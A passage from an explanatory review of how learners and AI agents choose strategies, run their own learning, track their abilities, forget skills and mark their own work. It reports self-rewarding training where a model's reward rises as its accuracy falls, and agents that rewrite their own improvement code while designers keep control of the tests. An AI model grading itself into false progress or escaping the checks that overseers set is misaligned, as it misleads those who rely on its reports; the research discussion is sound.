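Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the person adjusts the weights after every problem. The value of time is the rate at which the person has been earning rewards. To choose a strategy, the model draws a random set of weights from those that fit its experience so far and picks the best strategy under those weights. It therefore sometimes tries strategies it knows little about, which helps it avoid settling too early on a familiar one.

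To test the model, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists but very slow on long, badly ordered ones. Merge sort takes about the same time whatever the order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was the better choice. Older theories, in which people learn only how well a strategy does on average or for broad types of problem, predicted that participants would fail to adapt. However, some participants may have worked out which method to use from the instructions rather than from practice.

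If the problems are all alike, a learner only needs to know how well each strategy works on average. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *Model-Based Strategy Selection Learning*, found that the older theories could explain how people adapt to uniform problems but not how they switch strategies when the problems vary. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, used rational metareasoning to choose sorting algorithms for computers and did better than existing methods.

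Such a record would help the agent decide whether to retry or switch methods. The agent could do the same for methods of learning by predicting how much an hour of worked examples or an hour of unaided practice would raise its score.

### Should the learner run its own learning?

In most systems, people make the decisions about learning. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent can't keep improving across many fields unless it makes many of these decisions itself. It would have to assess its abilities and the available ways of learning, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether the plan worked. They call this metacognition intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions during learning, and extrinsic if a fixed procedure makes them.

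They give two reasons why a fixed procedure will eventually fail. It may not suit a new field, for example if it needs checkable answers and the new task has none. The agent may also outgrow it, for example if its ability to solve problems improves faster than its ability to check its solutions.

Their examples differ in how much the agent decides. STaR trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches a known right answer, and its designers fixed every part of the process. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and picks its next task. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum written by experts, but it learns every skill the same way. Liu and van der Schaar admit that these examples only suggest their conclusion, and they call for systematic tests.

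They also think that language models already have many of the necessary abilities, which may be too optimistic. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that had to set its own goals. It repeated tasks, represented itself poorly and had trouble judging what was worth remembering.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a gap-driven learner. A fixed step, which people designed for coding, takes past results and the current code and generates an instruction about what to improve. A hyperagent can rewrite that step too.

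The researchers tried both systems on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. These are the median scores from five runs on new tasks:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagent that can't change how it improves | 0.00 | 0.21 |
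| Full hyperagent | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The fixed loop failed outside coding, as Liu and van der Schaar would expect. But the full hyperagent's lead over the hand-adapted version wasn't statistically significant, and on coding the original system did about as well as the hyperagent. A fixed loop can therefore work if people redesign it for each field, though that is the repeated work Liu and van der Schaar want to avoid. The scores of zero on paper review also exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format.

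Some of what the hyperagents learned carried over to a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. On this task, the original improvement process made no progress in 50 rounds, while processes that had developed on the other two tasks produced large gains. The hyperagents' additions to their own code included a lasting memory and a way to track performance, which provide some of the monitoring that Liu and van der Schaar ask for.

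The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that outgrow their loop, because the underlying language models never changed. Designers also kept control of the tests and, in the main experiments, of the rule for choosing which versions to build on. That rule matters because an agent with a modest score may still be the best one to build on, much as a task with a low success rate may be the best one to practise. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers chose to guide the search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are.

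Liu and van der Schaar suggest dividing control between people and agents, because an agent left alone might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. For instance, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

### Outdated self-knowledge and unseen forgetting

Whoever runs the learning, records of ability go out of date. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes agents that update their estimated success rate in each field after every task:

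new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

Suppose an agent keeps a running estimate of its success rate, moving it a tenth of the way toward each new result, where a success is 1 and a failure is 0. If its true success rate jumps from 40% to 80%, the estimate will average about 66% after ten more tasks and take 22 tasks to cover nine tenths of the increase. With a larger weight on each result, the estimate would catch up faster but react more to luck.

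Such a formula doesn't help with a skill the agent has stopped using, because no new results come in. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) found that game-playing models lose skill in the parts of a game they don't visit early in further training, where they are getting no data.

Overall scores can hide such losses. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, report that further training raised one model's score on a set of Olympiad problems from 42.5% to 56.6%. But 9.2% of the problems were ones it had solved before and now got wrong, so it must have newly solved about 23%. In their own training runs, the share of a test's questions that the model answered correctly at some point during training but got wrong at the end ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%.

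The higher figures probably include a lot of luck. They come from a multiple-choice test with four options, and a model that guessed at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract the losses that guessing would produce:

expected false losses = (share wrong before / (options − 1)) × share wrong after

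A model that only guesses among four options would answer (0.75 / 3) × 0.75, or about 19%, of the questions correctly at first and incorrectly later, so it would seem to forget them without having known any. After correcting for this guessing, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used models, with more in cultural and factual knowledge.

The agent can check for forgetting by retesting itself on a sample of problems. Suppose it used to solve 95% of a kind of problem, and it now tries 20 of them and resumes practice if it fails four or more. It would resume practice less than 2% of the time if its success rate were still 95%, and about three times in four if the rate had dropped to 75%.

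An agent that fails a retest may still have the skill. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that left out some of its rules. They soon stopped using those rules in their writing, but lost the ability to follow them in context only after much longer training. A short refresher may therefore be enough if the agent retests early. The agent can also mix old material into its practice. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting, and that language models can generate suitable material themselves.

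### When the learner marks its own work

All these estimates depend on correct marking. Without an answer key, a language model can treat its own most common answer as the right one and train towards it. Suppose an agent does this on a problem where it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts and the right answer in the other 40%. It marks the wrong answer as correct and practises until it gives that answer every time. By its own marking, its success rate has risen from 60% to 100%, but its real success rate has dropped from 40% to zero. An agent that used learning progress to choose what to practise would count this as a 40-point improvement and choose more of the same.

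*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that every self-rewarding method it tested helped at first and then failed, with the model's reward rising as its accuracy fell. The methods help early on because the answer a model favours is often right. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels, which is good evidence that those labels caused the collapse. But removing them requires an answer key, so the paper proposes obtaining correct answers for selected problems.

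The damage can also spread between problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to changes that many problems share, and reports that in extreme cases a model gives the same answer to every problem. Collapse got worse as the number of training problems grew, so adding problems doesn't protect a learner that grades its own answers. A better safeguard is for the agent to check its progress on problems that it never trains on and whose answers come from an outside source.
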